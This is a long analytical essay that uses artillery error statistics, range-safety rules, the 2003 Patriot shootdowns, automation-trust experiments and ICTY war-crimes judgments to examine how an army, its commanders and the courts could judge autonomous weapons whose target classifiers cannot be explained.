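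Testers who show the classifier one object in each of many areas will measure a 5 per cent error rate in all these cases. To tell the cases apart, they have to show it several objects in each area and count the areas where it fails on more than one. With two objects in each of 400 areas, the classifier would fail on both in about one area if its errors were independent, and in about 20 areas if the fault were fully shared.

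A second design may not remove a shared fault if both designs learned from the same pictures. Shaya trained three quite different networks on the frames of ground from MSTAR, and all three could learn from the background, scoring 62, 73 and 79 per cent. These scores do not show whether the networks made mistakes on the same pictures, which an army would need to know before mixing them in one attack.

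Armies have long used weapons whose largest error is shared across shots. When a gun's mean point of impact is offset from the target, the offset affects every shell in the mission. In Lebegern's figures for a howitzer firing at 6,000 m, this offset accounts for about 86 per cent of the variance in where shells land, and ordinary scatter accounts for the rest.

But an artillery offset usually affects only one mission, while a fault in a classifier affects every weapon that runs the software until somebody finds and corrects it. Gunners can also estimate how far shells with an offset will miss, whereas a drone may attack any object it misjudges in its search area. A fault that repeats is easier to learn from, though, because once one unit has found it, a warning or a software update can help every other unit.

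The harm from a shared fault depends partly on how quickly somebody can stop the weapons. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that a weapon that waits for approval before each attack gives its operator a chance to notice the fault. A weapon that does not wait may keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition, and if every copy has the fault, an army could suffer "mass fratricide". Scharre was reasoning about weapons that mostly did not yet exist, so this was not an estimate of how likely such a disaster is. Requiring approval provides less protection if the operators have all learned to accept the machine's answer.

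### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot classified objects in the sky using human-written rules, so its engineers could read the criteria it applied. Its main task was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot a substantial success as a missile defence because it engaged all nine missiles that threatened its assigned areas and probably stopped every one.

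Several operational tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that later software did not fully correct this, and that the information was not added to training or procedures. Users either never heard about the problem or did little about it. The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and let them keep believing that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

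Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic challenge, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had limited information about other aircraft nearby.

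The inquiry also criticised the classification rule as too broad. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Training had concentrated on general threats and not on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path changed.

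US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's officials said the transponder's failure had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that the crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but its finding on the criteria means that doing so contributed to the shootdown.

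Commanders then ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so that somebody would take a second look before firing. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains why this failed on 2 April. When a ballistic missile appeared on the display, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless somebody stops it. The system fired within seconds and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

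The accounts differ on what went wrong in the software. CNA reports that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, although an American radar aircraft had already reported it as friendly. Hawley writes that radar interference created a false missile track, and that the interceptor found the F/A-18 when it searched for its target. The Defense Science Board noted that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes. If Hawley is right, even a complete table of how often Patriot mistook each kind of aircraft for a missile would have omitted this error.

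Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in the war, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The error rate looks tiny when compared with everything the system might have fired at. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and there were about 60 Patriot units, so the units had up to 2.5 million chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft, though the true number was smaller because many flights never came near most of the units. But friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even very rare errors could make up a large share of the attacks, as with the buses and tanks. Testers would need about three million observations without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that such an error rate was below one in a million.

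After the second shootdown, the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The Army later added checks before firing and began teaching trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley, who had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, still considers the training too short. The Defense Science Board also recommended giving operators more control. A US Navy ship also mistook an American jet for a Houthi missile and shot it down in December 2024, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

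Patriot's readable rules did not prevent the Tornado's loss, but they let investigators identify an overly broad criterion and say how to narrow it. Engineers who found a similar fault in a trained classifier could retrain it with added pictures of descending aircraft. They would have to measure its other error rates again, because retraining can change answers that used to be right.

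## How commanders turn figures into safety rules and corrections

Armies place restrictions and checks on most weapons, like those the US Army added to Patriot after the 2003 shootdowns. On a training range, staff keep people well away from the target even if the gun's probable error is small. In war, an observer often watches where the first shells land. If commanders relied on such measures as well as on the figures, an army that cites artillery as a precedent for using an opaque classifier has to show that it can provide similar measures for the classifier.

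### From scatter to a danger area

The U.S. Army and Marine Corps' *Range Safety* (2025) sets the danger areas for American training ranges. For small arms, range staff start with a wedge that normally extends 5° either side of the line of fire, to allow for scatter. They then add the greatest distance a projectile may bounce sideways. For a 12-gauge shotgun slug, the resulting danger area depends heavily on what the slug hits.

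| | Earth or water | Steel or concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest distance the slug can travel | 1,073 m | 1,073 m |
| Furthest point at which a sideways ricochet is likely | 710 m | 830 m |
| Half-width of the 5° wedge at that point | 62 m | 73 m |
| Greatest sideways ricochet | 125 m | 287 m |
| Total half-width | 187 m | 360 m |

The danger area is almost twice as wide over concrete as over earth, although the slug flies no further. Soldiers who fire from fixed positions may, with approval, use a wedge of 2° instead of 5°, which would narrow the area over earth by 37 m on each side. For explosive projectiles, staff add further strips to contain fragments from a burst at the edge. For bombs, they also allow for failures and for a bomb that enters the ground and comes out again.

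Some rules make the hazard more predictable. A bullet that hits a flat steel target breaks up, and most of the pieces fly within 20° of the target's face, travelling up to 45 m. A warped or cracked target scatters them unpredictably, so the rules require staff to replace it.

Artillery crews build safety margins from the firing table's probable error. The gunnery manual of the U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps defines a "fork" as the change in barrel elevation that moves the centre of a group of shells by four probable errors, and crews use it to calculate their lowest safe elevation. A margin of two forks is eight probable errors. If scatter were the only error, about one shell in 30 million would fall that far short.

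That tiny probability leaves out the offset of the group's centre. In Lebegern's figures, eight probable errors of scatter at 6,000 m equal 152 m. With the offset included, a shell has about a one in 45 chance of falling at least 152 m short, where friendly troops might be.

### The one-in-a-million boundary

The U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps aim for a probability of no more than one in a million that a munition or hazardous fragment escapes the danger area, both for ground weapons and for weapons dropped or fired from aircraft. As with Patriot's rare misclassifications, showing this by testing alone would take many trials. Testers would have to fire about three million rounds without an escape, and repeat the test for each weapon, type of ammunition and kind of ground.

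Analysts therefore calculate the boundaries with models or derive them from laboratory data. *Proof of Concept of the Range Ignition Probability Tool* describes a model from Picatinny Arsenal, an Army research centre, that combines physical measurements, aiming errors and a ricochet model built from laboratory and field experiments. The tool's developers adapted the Picatinny model to predict where training would start fires, because very few ranges had records of where past fires began.

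Danger areas, like firing tables, are a poor precedent for relying on test results without a theory, because nobody could establish such a low probability without knowing how projectiles fly and bounce.

As on British ranges, the boundary is reliable only if people follow the rules, because the two services' policy leaves human error out of the calculation. Suppose units fire 200,000 rounds a year on one range. If one round in a million escapes the boundary, they should expect one escape every five years. If someone also fires in a dangerous direction once in 100,000 rounds, they should expect two more escapes every year, even though the calculated boundary is correct.

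Soldiers may use the danger area's boundary without understanding the model behind it, but if a round leaves the area, units there must stop firing that munition and weapon until someone has determined the cause. The same rule would be hard to apply to an opaque classifier. If a drone attacked a bus, and this error fell outside its predicted pattern, engineers might need months to find the cause, and every drone with that software would have to stay on the ground until then.

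### Who may accept more risk

Commanders can reduce a danger area if a hill or wall makes a smaller one safe, or let people into it who would normally have to stay outside. In the US Army, only a senior commander who is at least a brigadier general can approve such a deviation, and the decision cannot be delegated. The Marine Corps allows some colonels to approve deviations. Anyone requesting one must explain why it is necessary, what the hazards are and how much risk will remain.

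A named commander approves and answers for any deviation from the one-in-a-million goal. The approval lasts no more than a year, and any accident under it suspends it automatically until an investigation is complete and the commander has reconfirmed it. If a danger area would extend beyond the base, specialists must also check the deviation with a probabilistic model.

In combat, these rules are only advisory, and American soldiers use "risk estimate distances", the distances from a target at which troops have a 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent chance of being incapacitated. A ground commander who asks for fire closer than the 0.1 per cent distance accepts responsibility for the extra risk to the troops.

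The range figure of one in a million and the combat figure of one in a thousand measure different things, so the combat figure is not simply a thousand times more permissive. The range figure is the chance that something dangerous leaves an area, whether or not it hits anyone. The combat figure is the chance that a particular soldier at a particular distance, lying down and wearing winter clothing and a helmet, becomes unable to take part in an assault within five minutes.

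A standing civilian in summer clothes is in more danger at the same distance. A soldier who can still fight for the first five minutes after being wounded might also not count as incapacitated, even if the wound would kill him the next day. The figure suits a commander deciding how close to friendly troops to bring fire, but a staff that used it to forecast civilian casualties would underestimate them. Commanders also have reason to weigh the risk to their own troops, but nearby civilians may have no one to represent them.

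### A boundary around an autonomous weapon

An army could calculate a danger area for a drone that chooses its own targets. Suppose the drone must turn back at a line on the map. Its estimate of its position may be off by 50 m, it can glide 500 m if its motor fails, and its warhead throws dangerous fragments 200 m. To protect people outside the search area, staff would add these distances and extend the danger area 750 m beyond the line.

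None of these distances depends on how the classifier works. If a separate, simple program enforces the line, engineers can explain and test that program even though they cannot explain the classifier. This makes a geographic limit one of the easier safeguards to justify for an opaque weapon, but engineers would still need to know what happens when an enemy jams the satellite signals the drone navigates by.

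But the limit doesn't protect anyone inside the line. A range's danger area is safe because staff keep out everyone except those with a reason to be there, such as gun crews and observers. In a town at war, people live inside the boundary. If 30 buses are there and the drones mistake one in ten for an armoured vehicle, they will attack three on average, even if the chance of a drone crossing the line is one in a million. Trumbull's exclusion zones around schools help in the same way as a danger area, by keeping the weapon and the buses apart.

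The Marine Corps already uses boundaries for machines whose movements shooters cannot predict. Some of its ranges have wheeled robot targets that can move at random. The officer in charge must check the limits of the box they may move in, the operators must keep control of them throughout, and a safety officer orders an immediate ceasefire if anything looks unsafe. The robots are unarmed, so the box only has to limit where they go. A drone also needs a safeguard against attacking the wrong object within its boundary.

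Armies also draw boundaries in combat. Forces may not fire into a "no-fire area", or let the effects of their fire reach it, unless the headquarters that set it up gives clearance or they are defending themselves against an enemy engaging them from inside it. They may fire into a "free-fire area" without further coordination, though the law of war still applies. A drone could have both kinds of area on its map, but someone has to decide in advance what each area contains and change the map when people move.

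A geographic limit serves as a danger area only where a commander would accept an attack on every vehicle inside it, as with sensor-fuzed munitions. If the traffic there would make the commander refuse, the limit still caps how many vehicles are at risk, but only the classifier distinguishes among them.

### Calibrating a gun

Danger areas limit the harm from an error, but gunners also reduce the error itself, often without learning what caused it. They begin with the gun. Howitzers of the same model differ even when new, and the U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps do not consider a muzzle velocity gap of 4 m/s between the fastest and slowest in a battalion unusual. In Dickinson's worked table for a steep shot at 10,000 m, each m/s changes the range by about 17 m. Two howitzers that differ by 4 m/s would therefore land their shells nearly 70 m apart if fired with the same settings.

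To calibrate a howitzer, a crew measures the velocity of several rounds and corrects the results for shell weight and propellant temperature. It then compares them with the standard velocity in the firing table. The gunnery manual breaks the difference into two parts:

velocity variation = shooting strength of the weapon + ammunition efficiency

Many factors contribute to these two terms, including barrel wear, the barrel's reaction to recoil and the shape of the metal band around the shell. Crews normally account only for barrel wear, propellant efficiency and shell weight, because the other factors generally change the velocity by no more than 1.5 m/s, or about 26 m of range in the steep shot.

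Calibration is specific to the ammunition as well. A howitzer that fires 3 m/s fast with one production lot of propellant may not do so with the next, so it is best to measure each combination of howitzer and lot. Crews can estimate the muzzle velocity for a combination they have not measured, but less accurately.

Other effects are impossible to correct. The last charge fired can affect how a barrel behaves, so the first shell after a switch to a smaller charge may leave unpredictably fast. Gunners know roughly when this happens and still use the howitzer.

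This supports the view that users can manage without a full account of causes, although the crew does know that the causes affect muzzle velocity and can measure it on the gun it is about to use. A classifier has no single equivalent measurement. Testers can measure each copy's error rates, but copies with identical software and sensors will differ little, and the important variation is in the scenes they process.

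### Registering on a known point

To register, a battery fires at a point whose position it knows and compares where the shells land with where they should have landed. The crew allows for the weather and any other conditions it has measured. The remaining difference might come from an unmeasured gust, a fault in the firing table or something else. According to the Army's gunnery manual, which Lebegern quotes, gunners group all the unknown variations together for convenience and call them "velocity error".

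Suppose a crew fires the steep shot above at a known point 10,000 m away, and the shells land 52 m short. The crew divides 52 m by 17.3 m per m/s and records a velocity error of 3 m/s. The true cause may be that the air is 1.25 per cent denser than the weather report indicated, which would also make the shells land 52 m short. If the crew fires at the same point again, adding 52 m to the range works equally well in both cases.

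If the crew then switches to a nearer target, the right correction depends on the cause. Suppose that at the new range each m/s changes the range by 12 m and each per cent of air density changes it by 20 m. The crew corrects for 3 m/s by adding 36 m, but the denser air reduces the range by only 25 m, so the shells land 11 m too far. A correction without a known cause is most reliable near the conditions in which the crew measured it.

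Gunners therefore use a registration only within set distances and directions from the known point, and only for a limited time. A large change in propellant temperature can make even a very recent registration useless. To prevent this, crews try to keep later shells as similar as possible to the ones they registered with. They store ammunition off the ground and out of direct sun, with at least six inches (15 cm) of air at the sides, and fire it in the order they unpacked it.

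Gunners who understand why their shells miss may be able to apply a correction from one type of shell to another. US Army testers investigated whether a battery could register with the ordinary M107 shell and use the result for the M483A1, a cluster shell with a different shape and weight. They expected this to work because wind, air density and variations in muzzle velocity affect both shells in the same way.

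### Watching the shells land

When an observer can see the target, the crew needs even less information about causes. The U.S. Army treats the observer, the firing unit and the fire direction centre, which calculates the gun settings, as a single team. The observer reports whether each shell lands beyond the target or short of it. According to Lebegern, the crew normally moves its fire back and forth until two shells land 100 m apart with the target between them. It then aims halfway between them and fires for effect, meaning it stops adjusting and fires to damage the target.

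In this example, the first shell lands 230 m beyond the target. The distances leave out scatter.

| Shell | Change ordered | Where it lands |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 230 m beyond |
| Second | 400 m nearer | 170 m short |
| Third | 200 m further | 30 m beyond |
| Fourth | 100 m nearer | 70 m short |
| Fire for effect | 50 m further | 20 m short |

The observer only had to say which side of the target each shell fell on, not measure how far it missed. Four shells reduced the error from 230 m to 20 m, and nobody needed to know whether the wind or the map had caused it. This fits Dickinson's estimate that a hit takes three or four rounds.

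In practice, scatter can lead the observer to order a correction in the wrong direction. With a probable error of 19 m, about one in seven shots will land short even when the group is centred 30 m beyond the target. In Lebegern's figures, the group's centre is still off target by more than the ordinary scatter after adjustment.

Observed fire is the best artillery precedent for knowing how a weapon performs without knowing why. It works when an observer can see the errors and knows which way to correct them, the next shell would miss in much the same way without a correction, and the crew can fire again. Corrections can't protect a family whose house is 230 m beyond the target from the first shells, so the method is much easier to defend where those shells can fall on open ground.

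A search drone that destroys itself in its first attack meets few of these conditions. If nobody sees the attack, nobody can correct for any error. If the drone sends back a picture of a bus, the crew knows the classifier made a mistake but not which way to adjust it. A stricter threshold might prevent the next mistake or only make the classifier miss more tanks.

An army could instead register the classifier without firing. It could fly an unarmed drone over the area on the day and have analysts check every object the classifier labels a target. Suppose the drone examines 20 civilian vehicles. If the false-alarm rate has risen from 1 per cent in tests to 30 per cent in that area, there is less than one chance in a thousand of seeing no false alarms. If the rate has risen only to 5 per cent, there is a 36 per cent chance of seeing none, in which case the analysts would miss the increase.

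Such a flight can therefore expose a gross failure but not confirm a low error rate. Like a gun registration, its result would apply only for a limited time and over similar ground in similar light. Nobody yet knows how to set those limits for a classifier. The analysts also have to identify the vehicles correctly themselves. But the method doesn't require anyone to explain how the classifier works, and it would catch some of the faults that make test figures dangerous to rely on in an unfamiliar place.

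### Whether people use a stated error rate well

A human operator's checks help only if the operator relies on the machine to the right extent. Psychologists have tested this by giving people an imperfect aid and varying what the participants know about it.

In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students judged whether photographs of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with advice they believed came from either a machine or another person. When students were told that the machine had made far fewer errors than they had, most still chose to rely on their own answers. The students rated machines more highly than human helpers but were more likely to reject good advice from a machine. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that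 people expect machines to be perfect and so react strongly to a machine's mistakes.

*The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three more studies in which students did a similar task. The students trusted the aid at first. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the experimenters had explained why it might go wrong. The explanation made them trust and rely on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted.

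This gives some support to Wood's concern that explanations could create false confidence. But the students received a general reason for errors, not an engineer's analysis of a particular mistake. The result is a reason for caution about giving users a reassuring account of a weapon, but it provides little evidence about whether engineers should have a detailed one.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested the effect of telling users how reliable an aid is. Their 24 participants decided whether to shoot at figures in a simulation. In some trials they had an aid that identified friendly soldiers by an electronic reply, as Patriot does with aircraft. Anyone who did not reply was "unknown", and could be an enemy or a friend whose equipment had failed. Every participant worked without the aid and with it at different levels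 of reliability, but the experimenters told only half of them the level.

The right response to "unknown" depends on what share of unknown figures are enemies. Suppose the share is 80 per cent, or odds of four to one. If a soldier glimpses an unknown figure whose appearance is three times as likely for a friend as for an enemy, the combined odds are four to three that it is an enemy. If only two thirds of unknown figures are enemies, the same glimpse makes the odds three to two that it is a friend.

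The experimenters measured how much the aid changed each participant's readiness to shoot. This change matched the aid's actual reliability more closely among participants who had been told the figure. In this experiment, then, stating the error rate helped participants judge how much to rely on the aid, and they did not need an explanation of how it worked. However, while participants who trusted the aid more relied on it more, their beliefs about its reliability did not by themselves predict how much they did so.

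In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared ways of displaying reliability during a similar task and found that the design of the display also affected how appropriately people relied on the aid. A rate in a manual may have less effect than the same rate shown beside the target.

The stated reliability of an "unknown" response can become wrong even if the equipment doesn't change. Suppose an area contains 100 enemy soldiers and 100 friendly ones, and 25 of the friendly soldiers' devices fail to reply. Of the 125 unknown people, 80 per cent are enemies. If 100 civilians without devices then enter the area, the share falls to 44 per cent. A soldier still relying on the first figure would greatly overestimate the chance that an unknown person was an enemy, however well the experimenters had taught its use.

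There is less evidence from soldiers, and it addresses a different question. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017), 28 soldiers had to find and identify simulated people by day and at night. An imperfect system highlighted some of the people, which improved detection, especially at night. In some conditions, the system was more likely to highlight enemies than friends, or the reverse. The soldiers' judgements shifted with this bias, but by less than they should have. Reiner and colleagues suggested that telling users about a known bias might help.

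*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) describes a much larger experiment, in which 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to be slightly averse to its advice, those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. How the experimenters described the adviser also made a difference. An officer who has taken one short course on AI may therefore be more likely to over-trust a classifier than one who has taken none, although the study did not test officers.

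In all these experiments, the person using the aid also saw the scene and could overrule the aid. A commander who launches a search drone may see neither the vehicle nor the classifier's answer, and must decide beforehand, using the error rates, whether and where to launch. Wang and colleagues' participants received a figure that already applied to the people in front of them. Similarly, a staff could use local traffic counts to estimate the share of attacks that would be on the wrong target, instead of giving its commander only the classifier's false-alarm rate.

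## How courts have judged commanders by their weapons' known error

Commanders use a weapon's expected error to plan an attack, and prosecutors can later use the same figure to argue that the commander knew where the shells would land. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court in The Hague, heard this argument in several cases about the wars of the 1990s.

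The judges could convict someone of attacking civilians only if they found that the person did so wilfully. *Prosecutor v. Dragomir Milošević* (ICTY, 2007) explains that this includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence. A person is reckless if they accept that a result might happen without being certain that it will. A commander might therefore be convicted for firing into a city despite knowing about the weapon's scatter, but might escape conviction if they had never thought about it.

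### Rockets over Zagreb

On 2 and 3 May 1995, rockets hit Zagreb, the Croatian capital, killing seven people and injuring 214. Milan Martić, president of a breakaway Serb republic in Croatia, had ordered the attacks in response to a Croatian offensive. His forces used the M-87 Orkan, an unguided rocket intended mainly for attacking soldiers and armoured vehicles. Each rocket released 288 bomblets over about two hectares, and each bomblet contained 420 pellets that could kill at ten metres.

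In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2007), the judges put the error of the rockets fired at Zagreb at about 1,000 m in any direction at their maximum range of 50 km. The launchers were between 47 and 51 km from the city. The judges relied largely on Jožef Poje, an artillery expert, who gave the dispersion at 49 km as an ellipse of 972 by 1,032 m. The two figures agree only if Poje measured from the centre of the ellipse, since an ellipse measuring 1,032 m from end to end would mean an error of only about 500 m.

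That difference greatly affects the chance of a hit. Martić's army reported firing at the Croatian defence ministry, among other targets, and a witness said the ministry's complex measured 300 by 400 m. If the ellipse contains practically all the rockets, its edge is four probable errors from the centre. On that assumption, if the crew aimed at the middle of the complex, about 13 per cent of the rockets would open above it with an error of 1,000 m, and about 42 per cent with an error of 500 m. Even with the smaller error, more than half would scatter their bomblets over other parts of the city.

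The judges found that the rocket, fired from that distance, was "incapable of hitting specific targets", without calculating a hit probability. Martić's lawyers pointed out that Zagreb contained military targets, but the judges considered this irrelevant because the rocket could not be aimed at any one of them. Of the three targets in the army's report, only the airport was hit, by a single bomblet that landed in a car park.

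The judges then inferred from the weapon's indiscriminate character, and from Martić's knowledge of its effects, that he had wilfully made civilians the object of attack. They found that those involved already knew by 2 May what the rockets would do to Zagreb. The evidence of his knowledge was stronger for the second day, because they found that after the first day's media coverage the full impact was "known beyond doubt". An officer from Martić's army testified that people familiar with the Orkan knew it was meant for wide areas and could cause many casualties. Poje agreed that the consequences were easy to work out, but accepted that not everyone might know them.

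Despite the evidence of the rocket's inaccuracy, the judges acquitted Martić of persecution over the attack on Zagreb because they were not convinced that he had chosen the victims for their ethnicity. They thought he wanted to retaliate against Croatia and stop further attacks. According to the ICTY's appeal summary (2008), the trial chamber had sentenced him to 35 years for all his crimes together, and the appeals chamber left the sentence unchanged.

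### The 200-metre standard

In Martić's case, the judges reasoned from a weapon's error to what its user must have known. Ante Gotovina was a Croatian general whose artillery shelled Knin and three other Serb-held towns in August 1995. In his case, the judges tried to infer where the crews had aimed from where the shells had landed.

The trial chamber decided that any shell landing within 200 m of a legitimate target had been fired at that target. It treated impacts further away as evidence of an unlawful attack, according to the judgment reproduced in ICRC's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*. The chamber reasoned that a shell could not land so far from a target by accident, as the International Crimes Database's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* explains. The judges also had to rule out targets missing from their list. They found that the Croatian army had no way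 to spot moving police or military vehicles in the towns, so crews could not have been firing at those.

The court sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison. tportal's *Gotovina defence* (2012) reports that his lawyers argued at the appeal hearing that the judges had invented the rule so that prosecutors would not have to prove that the targets were civilian. In his ICTY notice of appeal, Gotovina argued that only 1 to 5 per cent of the shells were in dispute, that most of those had fallen in empty fields, and that the standard would make lawful warfare impossible.

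According to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, twelve military experts also told the appeals chamber that military practice had never established a 200 m limit and that such a limit was "inconsistent with operational reality". They added that even if the limit were right, only 4 per cent of the shells had missed military targets.

The 4 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the trial chamber knew the exact point of impact for only some of the shells that fell on Knin. If investigators had located the points of impact for one shell in four, 4 per cent of all the shells fired would be 16 per cent of those they had located.

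The experts' objection to a fixed limit is stronger, as American figures for a different gun illustrate. Matts and Ellis estimated a standard deviation of 108 m for a howitzer using a two-hour-old weather report. At that level of error, about 6 per cent of its shells would land more than 200 m beyond the target or short of it, even if the whole crew was trying to hit it. Their estimates put the share at about 57 per cent with no weather report.

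The 200 m rule can also hide unlawful fire. Suppose a town covers 2.5 square kilometres and has ten military targets far enough apart that the 200 m circles around them do not overlap. The circles cover about half the town, so if a commander shelled it at random, the rule would count about half the shells as aimed at military targets.

Distance can still be useful evidence if the court knows the gun's real error. In the invented town, half of the randomly fired shells land outside all the circles, compared with at most 6 per cent of shells from a careful crew with a recent weather report. An impact outside the circles is therefore at least eight times as likely under random fire. Without a weather report, up to 57 per cent of the careful crew's shells might land outside the circles, so the same impact might not be evidence of random fire. Even many distant impacts may not settle the question,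 because twenty shells that land together 250 m from a barracks may share one error in the weather report.

On 16 November 2012, the appeals judges unanimously held that the trial chamber had erred in deriving the standard. According to the ICTY transcript, they found no indication that the evidence suggested a margin of 200 m. The Institute for War and Peace Reporting quotes the presiding judge, Theodor Meron, as saying that the trial chamber had used distance from a target as its "cornerstone and organising principle". The majority did not think the convictions could stand without the standard, and they acquitted Gotovina and his co-defendant, Mladen Markač.

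Judges Pocar and Agius dissented. Misetic (2012), one of Gotovina's lawyers, describes and rejects a common criticism of the acquittal, that the majority concentrated on the 200 m standard and neglected the rest of the evidence. The disagreement was about how much of the case still held without the standard, not about whether 200 m was a sound figure.

The appeals chamber's ruling leaves room for judges to infer intent from where shells land, using a margin of error based on evidence about the particular guns, ranges and conditions. That margin would vary from one firing to another and would be much harder to apply than a single distance for four towns.

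### Bombs without a firing table

From August 1994, Dragomir Milošević (not the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević) commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo. His forces attached rockets to aircraft bombs weighing roughly 100 or 250 kg and fired them from the backs of trucks.

Witnesses disagreed widely about how far these modified air bombs could miss. Thomas Knustad, a Norwegian UN observer, testified at Milošević's trial that the error could be as much as a kilometre. SENSE's *Targets of Modified Air Bombs* reports that Stevan Veljović, a former operations officer of the corps, gave an even larger figure at the trial of the Bosnian Serb political leader Radovan Karadžić. According to SENSE's *Were 'Sows' in Sarajevo Accurate or Not?*, Zorica Subotić, a ballistics expert for the defence of the Bosnian Serb military commander Ratko Mladić, said the bombs were as accurate as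 any other artillery.

| Who gave the figure | Trial | How far a bomb could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Subotić, defence expert | Mladić | Up to 200 m, with one miss of 480 m |
| The prosecutor, questioning Subotić | Mladić | 250 m on each side |
| Knustad, UN observer | Milošević | 1 km |
| Veljović, former corps officer | Karadžić | 2 km |

A defence witness at Milošević's trial said that nothing would remain standing within 150 m of an explosion. If practically all the bombs land within 200 m of the target, which is Subotić's figure, about 87 per cent will land within 150 m of it, and the bomb is a crude but usable weapon against a large headquarters. If the limit is 1 km, which is Knustad's figure, only about 8 per cent will land that close, and the rest will destroy something else.

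A firing table could have narrowed the dispute, but according to SENSE, nobody produced one for these bombs at any of the Hague trials. Subotić said she had handled the tables during the war and had not seen them since. She also mentioned tables drawn up in Belgrade in 2001 for a weapon that was "more or less" technically identical. Tables made six years after the attacks could help show how the bombs flew, but not what Milošević knew when he ordered their use.

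Milošević's trial judgment doesn't cite a series of test shots for the bombs' accuracy either. It relies on people who saw the bombs in use and on Berko Zečević, a prosecution expert, who called them "uncontrollable". Zečević said that unguided rockets were inaccurate in any case, and that the corps had made matters worse by mounting them unprofessionally. Some defence witnesses had heard that corps soldiers died trying to use the bombs. SENSE's *Modified to Suit VRS Needs* reports that Milomir Šoja, an electronics engineer who had worked on one of the launchers, also called the bombs inaccurate and unreliable.

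Without a table, Zečević had to estimate the scatter from its causes. According to an ICTY transcript, Karadžić later cross-examined him about a passage that referred to the "simple sum" of several effects, such as variations in the bomb's mass and the rockets' thrust. Zečević agreed that firing tables normally allow for such effects. If he added independent errors directly, instead of adding their squares as ballisticians do, he overstated the total.

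Desimir Garović, a retired general who testified for Milošević, mainly disputed what the bombs did when they exploded. But he said that if Zečević's evidence was right, nobody could even begin to guess what such a bomb might hit. Veljović, also a defence witness, called the bombs "completely inaccurate".

The judges inferred an intent to terrorise civilians from "the very use" of such an inaccurate weapon. They also had an order of 6 April 1995, in which Milošević told a brigade to choose a target in one of two Sarajevo suburbs, where a bomb would cause the greatest casualties and damage. That order is much stronger evidence of his intentions than any figure for scatter. Another order, two weeks later, required crews to hit their target and to have extra bombs ready in case they missed. By itself this proves little, because gunners routinely expect their first shells to miss, but a crew that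 corrects its aim with 250 kg bombs in a crowded city is likely to kill people with each attempt.

The judges drew the same conclusion from the corps's mortars, but for the opposite reason. A prosecution expert had testified that a trained crew could land shells within 40 m of a target. The judges reasoned that, because the mortars were accurate and the crews skilled, the shells that struck civilians had been aimed at them. Defence lawyers suggested that a first mortar shell might miss by 128 m sideways and 312 m in range. The expert replied that first shells are generally less accurate than later ones. A single shell that hits a market is therefore much weaker evidence of intent than a series fired after the crew has had time to adjust its aim.

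IWPR's *Siege of Sarajevo Conviction Upheld* reports that appeals judges upheld Milošević's conviction for ordering attacks with the modified bombs. They reduced his total sentence from 33 years to 29, the term recorded in ICTY's *Fiche informative «Sarajevo» (IT-98-29/1) Dragomir Milošević*.

### What the judges expected commanders to know

The judges' reasoning in the three cases suggests that they expect a commander to know roughly how far a weapon may miss, but not why it misses, though they did not state this as a rule. No conviction depended on whether the commander understood ballistics. Martić's judges asked whether he knew what Orkan rockets would do to a city. Milošević's judges heard Zečević explain why the bombs went astray, but they did not require Milošević to have known this.

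Experts did need to know why a weapon erred. Where a weapon has no test figures, a court may have to reconstruct its error from its design, as Zečević tried to do. Opaque software would make that difficult, but investigators with a copy of the classifier used in an attack could run it on thousands of pictures and measure its error rates directly, which they could not do with a stock of old bombs and rockets.

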